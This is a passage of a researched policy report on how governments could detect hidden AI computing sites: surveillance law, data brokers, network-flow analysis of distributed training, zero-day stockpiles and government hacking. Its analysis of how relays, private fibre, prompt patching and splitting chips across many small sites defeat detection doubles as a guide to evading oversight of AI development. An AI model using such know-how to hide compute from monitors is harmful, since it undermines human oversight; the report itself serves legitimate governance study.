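The FBI's total has fallen by about 94% from 119,383 in 2022. The bureau had good reason to cut back. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, writes that a surveillance court found more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion. FBI staff had searched for information on people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

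Courts have also begun to treat searching communications as a separate legal question from collecting them. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, did so in 2019. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment when it searched for one US resident's messages without a warrant, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

According to an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), 98.9% of the FBI searches that the Justice Department reviewed complied with the rules. If that rate held for all 7,413 search terms in 2025, about 80 did not comply. But the rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as searches for U.S. persons, and there may have been others that it did not identify.

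In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to software filters that let analysts pick out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires, but it still renewed the programme. WIRED's article *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the ruling remained secret after the government's own September deadline for releasing it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that agencies could leave such searches out of their audits and annual counts. If so, the published totals are too low, and nobody outside the government knows by how much.

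### The agencies' case

Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's best-known figure, that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. This suggests that analysts use the programme heavily, but it does not show how much of the information they could have got elsewhere, or how much came from the searches for Americans that Congress is arguing about.

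According to ODNI, the number of identities that the NSA revealed nearly doubled in 2025 because of a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to break into American critical infrastructure. An agency has to know who the victims of an attack are to warn them.

Officials oppose a warrant rule because they think it would slow this kind of work. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that agencies should not need a second permission to look at information they have already collected lawfully. A federal privacy board that examined classified evidence in 2023 found the programme valuable, but its majority saw little justification for the FBI's huge number of searches for Americans and recommended requiring the court's approval for them.

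The lapse has given both sides new evidence. In November, the intelligence chiefs warned in a letter that delay would put lives at risk. But the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which cites The Intercept. He was concerned that companies might start to refuse to cooperate. The old orders are still in force, so his testimony is weak evidence of what would happen after they expire.

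### Bulk warrants in Britain

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives the intelligence services four powers that it explicitly calls "bulk", none of which requires a named suspect.

| Power | What the agency obtains |
|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Communications, mainly those of people outside the British Islands |
| Bulk acquisition | Records from telecommunications companies of who contacted whom, when and from where, without the content |
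| Bulk equipment interference | Data from large numbers of devices abroad, through a form of government hacking |
| Bulk personal datasets | Collections such as travel or financial records, mostly about people of no interest to the agency |

A minister must sign each bulk warrant, and a senior judge called a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect, except in some urgent cases. Agencies may examine the data only for purposes listed in the warrant. Analysts also need a targeted warrant to read the intercepted messages of someone known to be in Britain.

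Bulk acquisition is the power best suited to finding computing sites inside Britain, because it can cover domestic records. An agency could obtain data on the traffic of many networks and look for patterns typical of a large cluster. It would have to show that obtaining the data was necessary for national security and proportionate. That would be easier if it suspected a foreign operation than if it was routinely enforcing a compute threshold.

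David Anderson, a senior lawyer with access to secret material, reviewed the powers for the government in 2016. He found a proven case for three of them and a distinct but unproven case for bulk equipment interference, which the agencies had not yet used. His review is stronger evidence of usefulness than a percentage of briefings because he examined individual cases and asked whether other methods could have achieved the same result.

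The safeguards have not always worked. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier interception system had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants, though the court did not forbid bulk interception. In 2023 a British tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years unlawfully held data in systems without adequate controls on storage and deletion.

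### Orders that cross borders

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control even when they store it abroad. It also allows the United States to make agreements with other governments that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies. Without an agreement, investigators usually have to ask the other government for help, which can take many months.

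The United States' agreement with Britain took effect in 2022, and its agreement with Australia in 2024. By October 2024 British authorities had sent American providers more than 20,000 requests, while American authorities had sent British providers 63. The difference is so large because many people in Britain rely on American services.

These agreements do not give bulk access, because every order must concern a serious crime and identify a specific person, account or device. Foreign authorities also may not use an order to target Americans. The agreements would help an investigator who already suspected a company of hiding chips and wanted its cloud records from another country, but not an agency that wanted to search all cloud customers for an unknown cluster. They do not cover countries that have no agreement, such as China.

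### What China requires of companies

Chinese law imposes broader duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Under the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must give technical help to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation.

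The agencies must follow approval procedures, but no independent court has to authorise a demand, and the government publishes no figures comparable to ODNI's. Lawyers advising the Chinese company Huawei have argued that the laws do not oblige firms to build secret access into their products. Other scholars reply that a company would have no realistic way to refuse. Whether a company could refuse matters more than the wording of the laws, because a legal right gives no protection if no court will enforce it.

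The Chinese government can therefore probably learn more about computing inside China than the US government can about computing inside the United States. But China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese government's permission, so a firm that received an American order for such data might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

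For the customer, the difference is smaller than it looks. A Chinese firm that rents chips from an American provider has no right to a warrant under Section 702. The proposed reform would not change that, because it would protect only Americans.

### Data for sale

An agency can also buy data from *data brokers*, which combine and resell information they buy from apps, advertisers and internet companies. American law generally forbids phone and internet providers to give customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not stop them from selling many of those records to a broker, which can then sell them to the government.

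Agencies have treated such purchases as outside the Fourth Amendment, arguing that anyone could buy the same data. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* cast doubt on that view, but in both cases the police demanded the data rather than bought it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a purchase can also be a search.

In January 2022 a panel of advisers wrote a report for the director of national intelligence on *commercially available information*, their term for data that anyone can buy. The director released it in June 2023. The panel found that the data had clear intelligence value but that the agencies did not know how much they were buying, and it recommended a full inventory. It warned that buyers can often link supposedly anonymous records to named people, and that the data can reveal things the government could once have learned only through targeted surveillance.

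ODNI responded in 2024 with a policy that requires agencies to document their purchases of sensitive data and protect the data they buy, but does not require a warrant. The House passed a bill the same year that would have banned many purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. In November 2026 more than two dozen groups again asked Congress to close what they call the "data broker loophole". Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes their warning that AI makes it cheaper to analyse such data at scale.

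Purchased data can reveal facilities as well as people. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes. Two months later, observers noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria, where few other people used the app. Location data from the phones of a few hundred builders could reveal an undeclared construction site in the same way. A data centre in a city would be much harder to spot, because neighbours and passers-by carry phones too.

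Other countries can buy the same data. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has restricted sales of large sets of Americans' sensitive data to China and several other states. The restrictions on precise location data begin at 1,000 devices.

### An example with network flow records

Some brokers sell data about machines, such as *network flow records*. These logs show which internet addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. Internet companies keep them to manage traffic and detect attacks. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it buys such records, including records of traffic between addresses within the United States.

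Suppose eight sites are training one AI model together. The model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes two bytes, so a full update is 200 gigabytes. Once an hour, each site divides its update into eight parts of 25 gigabytes, keeps one and sends one to each of the other seven sites. Each site then combines the parts it has received and sends the result to the other seven.

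| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to each partner per hour | 2 × 25 GB | 50 GB |
| Sent by each site per hour | 7 × 50 GB | 350 GB |
| Sent by each site per day | 24 × 350 GB | 8.4 TB |
| Pairs of sites that exchange data | 8 × 7 ÷ 2 | 28 |

The volume alone would not attract attention, since it is about what 155 people use while watching high-definition video. The pattern is more unusual because the same eight addresses exchange equal amounts of data in both directions every hour, day and night. Backups flow mostly one way, and traffic to human users rises and falls with the time of day. Some scientific projects and companies that keep copies of a database in several cities produce traffic closer to this pattern, so an analyst would have a lead but no proof of AI training.

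Routers often log only one packet in a thousand to save space, but this would barely affect the estimate. At 1,500 bytes a packet, 50 gigabytes is about 33 million packets, and the log would contain about 33,000 of them. The random error would be around half a percent. A short email, however, might not appear in the log at all.

Partial coverage can also be enough to find every site. If a broker has complete records from the network that serves one of the eight sites, an analyst can see that site's seven partners and therefore all eight addresses. With records from four sites, the analyst can see 22 of the 28 pairs. With no records from any of them, the analyst can't see the group at all. Large companies often connect their sites by private fibre, and that traffic never reaches the networks from which brokers get their data.

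Encryption hides what the sites send but not how much or when. If the traffic passes through a relay, records collected near one site show the relay's address instead of the other site's. An analyst then needs records from the relay's other side to match the timing and volume. Similarly, a cloud provider's address may identify the provider without revealing the customer.

Even a complete set of flow records gives internet addresses, not street addresses. To learn where the machines are and who runs them, an analyst would have to ask the internet provider for the customer's name or compare the flow records with satellite images and power records. A provider in a rival state would probably refuse, and the remaining way to identify the machines from a distance would be to break into them.

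## Zero-day stockpiles and government hacking

An agency that has traced a suspicious site to an internet address can try to enter the machines there through a *flaw*, or vulnerability, which is a mistake that weakens a program's security. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw to gain access to a system. A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, who has had no time to fix it. A government's *zero-day stockpile* is the set of exploits for undisclosed flaws that it keeps for its own use.

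### Zero-days and known flaws

Software contains so many errors that a determined searcher can usually find one. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth to a hundredth as many after thorough review. A reviewed program of 10 million lines could still contain between 300 and 20,000 errors. Most errors do not affect security, and intruders can exploit only some of those that do.

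Intruders often break in without zero-days. Once a software maker learns of a flaw, it usually publishes a *patch*, or fix, but users may take months to install it. Until they do, an exploit for the known flaw works on their machines as well as a zero-day. Specialists call a known flaw an *n-day*, where n is the number of days since it became public. Ablon and Bogart think that many offensive operations, perhaps most, use known flaws. Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, said in 2016 that other ways of breaking in were easier, less risky and often more productive than zero-days. Zero-days matter most against operators who install patches promptly, and a company with a billion dollars' worth of chips has good reason to do so.

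Published counts of zero-days leave out most of what a government might hold. Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks attackers, counts a zero-day only if someone used it in an attack before a patch was available. It found 90 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). That count excludes exploits that an agency holds in reserve or uses without anyone noticing.

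### How governments find and buy exploits

Agencies employ researchers who look for flaws and write exploits. The exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to write after someone found the flaw. Almost a third took a week or less, and the slowest took 955 days.

Governments also buy exploits from contractors and brokers. One broker, Zerodium, advertised rewards of millions of dollars for flaws in important software such as Apple's iOS (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). Ablon and Bogart conclude that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. They attribute the price more to scarcity than to labour.

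Other governments buy finished surveillance products with exploits built in. Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* reports that spyware companies topped Google's list of groups that used zero-days in 2025, ahead of any state. The Israeli company NSO Group reportedly kept several exploits for the same kind of phone and switched to another whenever one was patched. According to Security Affairs' *Google GTIG*, groups linked to China used the most zero-days among states and often attacked network equipment to keep long-term access.

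A government that buys a hacking tool may never learn how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. The FBI said it had not bought the technical details, so it could not submit the flaw to the government's review of whether to tell Apple about it.

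Governments keep the size and contents of their stockpiles secret. With a list of the affected software, targets would know what to replace and software makers would know what to examine. The total alone would reveal less, but a sudden change in it could show that an agency had found a productive new way to find flaws or had lost some of its exploits. In 2016, a Columbia University team led by Jason Healey estimated that the United States held dozens of zero-days, far fewer than many people had assumed. The team worked from official statements and leaks, so the figure is an informed guess.

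### How a stockpile decays

An exploit loses most of its value when the software maker fixes the flaw it relies on, usually because someone else has found and reported it. Sometimes the maker removes the flaw by accident while rewriting the code.

Ablon and Bogart had rare access to a private exploit-writing group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Over half were still unknown to the public when the data ended. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted a year and a half or less and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock. Exploits bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average, which favours agencies that can write their own.

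Herr and colleagues found higher rates of rediscovery. They examined more than 2,600 serious flaws in four widely used programs and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library. An earlier version of the study gave higher figures for the two browsers, but some of the apparent duplicates in Chrome came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice.

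If others find a fixed share *r* of the stock each year, the share still undiscovered after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Share found each year | Where the rate comes from | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, typical one-year period | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all four programs | 87% | 51% | 26% |
| 13.5% | A mean life of 6.9 years | 87% | 48% | 23% |
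| 20% | Near the top of the range in Herr and colleagues | 80% | 33% | 11% |

Two of these rates differ greatly even though they come from the same RAND study. The 5.7% is a median over one-year periods, and the rate varied widely from one period to the next. The mean life comes from a statistical model of the 127 exploits with reliable dates. It implies losing about half the stock in five years, close to what the average from Herr and colleagues implies, so over that span the two studies may disagree less than their best-known figures suggest.

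The estimates differ widely over shorter periods. Ablon and Bogart put the share found within 90 days at 0.87%, while Herr and colleagues put it at 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android at three months. Part of the difference probably comes from the kinds of flaws studied. The private group chose flaws that were useful for attacks, whereas companies such as Google pay the public to report serious flaws of any kind, so many people search the same code.

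The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report, so a flaw that no one else finds in the early months may be less likely to be rediscovered later than the table implies. But people rarely report a flaw again once a patch is out, so these data are of little use for estimating the rate in a flaw's fifth year.

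Neither study measures whether a rival has secretly found the same flaw, which is what a government most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study, which could record a discovery only if it became public. Two spy agencies could use the same flaw for years, and it would still look undiscovered in the data.

An agency can hold several exploits for the same target in case some stop working. If each has a 75% chance of lasting five years, and their chances are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of three will last that long. If each has a 33% chance, the figure falls to 70%. The real figures would be lower, because someone who finds one flaw in a program often finds others nearby.

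### What AI changed in 2026

Both studies predate AI systems that can find serious flaws largely on their own. Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026) says that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found thousands of zero-days, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The article comes from Xint, a security company with an interest in the subject, which claims that its own team reproduced those findings and found 12 more zero-days in the same programs. If so, flaws that had survived far longer than the RAND average became findable almost at once, and by more than one organisation.

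Some evidence suggests that different people now find the same flaws more often. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* says that when the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026, he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the distributors of Linux, the operating system on most AI servers, to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same type of flaw made it public. These cases do not show how often flaws are found more than once, because they do not show how many flaws had only one finder. A shop's website is also much easier to test than the software an intelligence agency would target.

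The number of known flaws has grown. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's article on the results, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been seen in an attack.

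Attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, compared with eight in 2025. August accounts for much of the increase. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 zero-days in that month, so the average for the other seven months was between nine and ten. Attacks through known flaws grew faster, from two or three newly exploited flaws a month to about seven. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements. Anand tried this with patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and in 30 minutes had a working exploit that would once have taken experienced specialists days.

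Half of the flaws whose discovery Google attributed to AI let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's researchers caution that this is largely because people often point the AI systems at critical infrastructure. They also think public records undercount AI's discoveries, because no standard label identifies them. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker, a criminal, planned to use it on a mass scale.

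In March 2026, security leaders told Otto (2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*) that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. By June, according to the Xint article, users and makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found. OpenAI later published a five-stage plan for getting AI-found flaws fixed, which lets a program's maintainers decide who hears about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

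The American government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which checks reports of AI-found flaws, removes duplicates and passes the rest to software makers. Companies take part voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The Treasury, the Department of War and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA run it together. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

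These changes both harm and help a government with a stockpile. Its old exploits probably decay faster. If others found half of the remaining flaws each year, only about 3% would still be undiscovered after five years. But AI systems can also find replacements quickly, and slow patching keeps known flaws useful for longer. A large reserve of old exploits should therefore lose value compared with the ability to find and use new ones. This favours states with access to the best AI models and enough specialists to check the results.

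### How the United States decides

An *equities process* is the procedure a government uses to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), the American version, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), began partly because the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws too dangerous to leave unfixed. The current rules, which the White House published in November 2017, set out six steps.

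1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known reports it to a secretariat at the NSA. It recommends that the government either disclose the flaw or keep it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat tells the other agencies and asks whether the flaw affects their interests.
3. An agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If it objects, specialists from the agencies involved meet within seven business days to seek a compromise.
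4. The Equities Review Board, on which ten departments and agencies sit, makes the decision. It tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes by majority.
5. An agency that disagrees with the vote can take the matter to the National Security Council, which advises the president.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to inform the software maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

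A conference talk by Ablon sorts the interests at stake in disclosing a flaw into four groups: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and international partnership. The case for disclosure is stronger if the flaw is in software that runs American hospitals than if it is in a product that only a rival's army uses, where there is more reason to keep it secret. A flaw in Linux or Nvidia's software would be a hard case because American companies use them to run most of the world's AI chips.

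Some flaws never reach the board because the rules make exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners. In other cases, a contractor sells access without the technical details, so the buyer has nothing to submit. American law requires the intelligence agencies to tell Congress in an annual report how many flaws they excluded, but that part of the report is secret.

By law, the government should tell the public how many flaws it disclosed each year and how many of those the vendors then patched. It disclosed 39 in fiscal year 2023, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten came from earlier years, so the repeated review does sometimes reverse a decision to keep a flaw. The intelligence agencies don't collect information on how many were patched. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in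 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, adds that such figures should exist for every year since 2018, but that officials had released only those for 2023.

The number of flaws disclosed means little without the number kept. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review. At that rate, 29 new disclosures would mean about three flaws not disclosed. But the percentage is old and excludes flaws that skipped the review. A trivial flaw also counts as much in it as one that gives access to every Windows computer.

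Daniel ran the process at the White House under President Obama. He and Healey now argue that the flood of AI-found flaws requires the government to change the process. One reason is the timetable. A contested flaw can spend nearly three weeks in the steps before the board's vote, while attackers were using the flaw that an AI system found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure. A board that considers flaws one by one would also struggle if a single AI model found thousands.

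### What China requires of those who find flaws

Since September 2021, companies that sell software or network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Few companies can write and distribute a patch that quickly, so officials may know about a flaw while users are still exposed. The rule also bars researchers from publishing details before a patch is available, except in special circumstances, and from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

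In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in software that millions of servers used, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the government promptly.

The rule's stated purpose is to get flaws fixed, but it could also supply China's hackers with flaws to exploit. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the flaw reports it receives with a body whose partners include the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of zero-days. Neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council report traced a particular attack to a particular flaw report. Still,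 early access to such reports gives a spy agency an opportunity its rivals lack, even if it uses only a few of them.

The United States has no equivalent duty. American agencies have to find or buy flaws, and companies choose whether to send reports to Gold Eagle. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report flaws quickly to the authorities, but only those that attackers are already using.

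### EternalBlue and the case for disclosure

Governments keep software flaws secret because they have no other way into some targets. Daniel said in 2014 that disclosing a flaw could mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or reveal another flaw that hackers were already using. Supporters of stockpiles also doubt that disclosure protects users much. As Ablon and Bogart describe the argument, if flaws are plentiful, fixing one leaves many others, and if they are hard to find, outsiders are unlikely to find the same one. A state that gave up its exploits also could not be sure that its rivals would do the same.

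The main evidence on the other side comes from EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

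On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, and the health service estimated that about 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack. In June another program, NotPetya, spread using EternalBlue and other methods. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

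Defenders of the NSA reply that WannaCry did not use a zero-day. Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days, and up-to-date computers were safe from EternalBlue. Operators who had not installed the patch share some of the blame, but that does not excuse the NSA for keeping the flaw secret for the preceding five years. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, most organisations would have had years to patch or replace their machines. The NSA would also have lost five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

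The case also shows a weakness in the argument from rediscovery rates. North Korea did not have to find the flaw, because someone else had published the NSA's work. Theft can expose many exploits at once, including ones that nobody else would have found for decades. In July 2017, Herr and colleagues estimated that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. They dropped the estimate from their revised paper in October because nobody outside government knew enough about those flaws. Outsiders had already found one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release, but Herr and colleagues warn against treating this as a 20% rediscovery rate.

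Exploits can still be stolen. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components meant for the US government and its allies, and selling them to a Russian broker.

Critics also dispute the claim that flaws are so plentiful that patching achieves little. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome and Firefox, found that discovery and patching make it clearly harder for attackers to find flaws. Both browsers have large security budgets, so the finding is weaker evidence about neglected software, where one fix may well leave many similar flaws.

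AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because others are more likely to find it, but it also makes disclosure riskier for users who are slow to install the patch, because attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within an hour. The second risk is a reason to distribute patches faster, but a weak reason to keep a flaw secret, because the maker would have to fix it eventually and slow users would face the same danger then.

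### What an intruder could learn

A satellite image can show a data centre's location and rough size, but an intruder in the right part of its network could learn who uses it, what it runs and which other sites it works with.

Account records would show who is using the machines, which imagery cannot show in a building with several tenants. If a buyer had rented out its chips, these records would also be more reliable than the name on a sales record. Job records would show how many chips worked on each task and for how long, and so how much compute it used. If one training job ran on 8,000 H100s for 60 days at a third of their peak speed, it would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ in the slower 16-bit arithmetic. Either total would exceed a threshold of 10²⁵, although the site might look no different from one serving ordinary customers. The names, software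 and data involved could help show whether the job was training an AI model or simulating the weather. Network records could reveal a second site that satellite analysts had not thought to examine.

In 2014 *Der Spiegel* and the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had entered Huawei's network, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to *Der Spiegel*, the agency copied a list of 1,400 customers and internal documents. A similar list from a chip seller or cloud provider could lead an agency to sites under many different names.

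Google's research suggests that AI systems also have weak points. Google counted 212 flaws disclosed in 2026 in the software that runs finished models for users. Some could let an intruder use up a site's computing power or copy saved versions of a model. Flaws in the software that connects companies to AI services could expose users' private requests. But Google had confirmed attacks through only a handful of AI-related flaws, and had not yet seen anyone use a zero-day against AI infrastructure.

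Hacking can also produce misleading evidence. An operator may give projects code names, or plant false records if it suspects an intrusion. Access to one account may reveal only that customer's work. Evidence from hacking is hard to use in public, because showing it to the accused state may reveal how the agency got in. That state might not believe the agency was only spying, since the same access could be used for sabotage.

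### Court orders against hijacked machines

Governments have openly entered large numbers of computers to break up *botnets*, networks of machines that an intruder controls without their owners' knowledge. Until December 2016, American judges could authorise searches only within their own district, with few exceptions. Federal rules now let one judge issue a warrant covering hijacked computers in five or more districts.

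| Operation | Scale | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Qakbot, 2023 | More than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States | The FBI took over the botnet's communications and sent a program that removed the malicious software |
| Volt Typhoon's botnet, 2023–24 | Hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices | The FBI deleted the software that Chinese state hackers had used to hide their activity |
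| Flax Typhoon's botnet, 2024 | More than 200,000 devices worldwide | The FBI took over the control system and disabled the software on the devices |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | 4,258 computers and networks in the United States | The FBI, working with French authorities, told the software to delete itself |

These operations show that a government can act on hundreds of thousands of machines without visiting them. But they are weak evidence for the value of zero-days, because the authorities mostly used the botnets' own control systems, which already had access to the machines. They had to find and take over a few central servers, through which they could reach the rest. A central database for the Flax Typhoon botnet held more than 1.2 million records of devices that the hackers had controlled at some time.

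In 2019 French police, with a prosecutor's approval, took over the control server of Retadup, a botnet that used its victims' computers mainly to mine cryptocurrency. They removed the malware from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. This method wouldn't work on a company that trains models on its own machines, because it has no criminal control server to seize. It might also fail against AI agents spread over many machines, if they don't depend on a central server.

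The warrants were also narrow. In the Volt Typhoon case, the Justice Department said the FBI had not collected the content of anyone's communications from the routers. A warrant to read job records in a data centre would need a different justification, such as evidence that the records would reveal a crime. Exceeding a compute threshold is not a crime in the United States unless Congress makes it one.

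### Known targets and unknown ones

An operator can make entry much harder, though not impossible, by keeping its most important machines on a network with no connection to the internet. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, reached equipment on an isolated network, probably because someone carried it in. Ablon and Bogart note that Stuxnet used four zero-days in Microsoft products. Few targets justify that much effort, and the attackers already knew which plant they wanted to reach. A cluster that trains a model jointly with other sites cannot be completely isolated, because it must exchange data with them.

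The variety of software is another obstacle. An exploit usually works only on certain versions of one program, and an update can disable it even if nobody has noticed the flaw. But most AI clusters run Linux, and many use Nvidia's software, so one flaw could give access to sites belonging to many companies. Chinese sites with Huawei's chips use different chip software, which would need separate exploits. Companies also write their own job-management tools, and an agency might have to study each one before it could understand the records.

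Each time an agency uses an exploit, a defender may notice the intrusion and recover the code. The software maker can then fix the flaw for everyone, and the agency may lose access to every other target where it relied on that flaw. If each use has an independent 1% chance of being noticed, an agency that enters ten sites has about a 10% chance of being noticed at least once. That chance rises to 63% at 100 sites and exceeds 99% at 500.

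These numbers make zero-days a poor way to search for a hidden facility. An intruder needs a network address, and a hidden cluster need not respond to unsolicited connections from the internet. Even if an agency had a list of a thousand suspicious networks, it would probably lose the exploit before it had checked them all. Losing a known flaw matters less, so an agency could use known flaws more freely, but they would not work against any site that kept its software up to date. An agency with one good exploit would do better to save it for a site that already looked suspicious from imagery, sales records or traffic data.

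## How detection weakens when computers are small and scattered

A large computing facility leaves several strong traces, most of which fade as the facility shrinks. Suppose one owner has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which together draw about 100 MW. If the owner divides them evenly among more and more sites, the total stays the same, but each site looks more like the buildings around it.

| Number of sites | H100-equivalents at each | Power at each | Trace that disappears | Time for one site to perform 10²⁵ operations |
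|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 MW | None | 42 hours |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 MW | An unusual electricity load | 2½ weeks |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling towers | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 kW | Any distinctive cooling equipment | Nearly 5 years |

The times assume that the chips run at a third of their peak speed. The traces follow Koopmanschap and Barten, who looked for the size at which each detection method fails.

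### From one site to a thousand

At 100 MW, an observer can use several kinds of evidence, and few companies in the world could buy enough chips for such a site. At 10 MW, electricity use no longer distinguishes a data centre, because factories and hospital campuses have similar loads. Large cooling towers beside a small building are still unusual, so Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on satellites at this size.

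A 1 MW site has no cooling towers, because suppliers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead. Only about 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but that is still nearly 180,000 buildings, with 19% of the country's commercial floor space. A 100 kW site has only ordinary packaged air conditioning, and neither a photograph nor a meter reading would give an analyst reason to single it out.

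The chip purchases hardly change, because the owner still has to buy 100,000 H100-equivalents, however many addresses they go to.

Splitting computers among many sites also gives investigators more chances to find one. If each of a thousand small sites had an independent one-in-200 chance of being discovered in a year, the chance of at least one discovery would be above 99%. But each site would hold only 0.1% of the chips, so the value of finding one would depend on whether its invoices, equipment or staff led investigators to the others.

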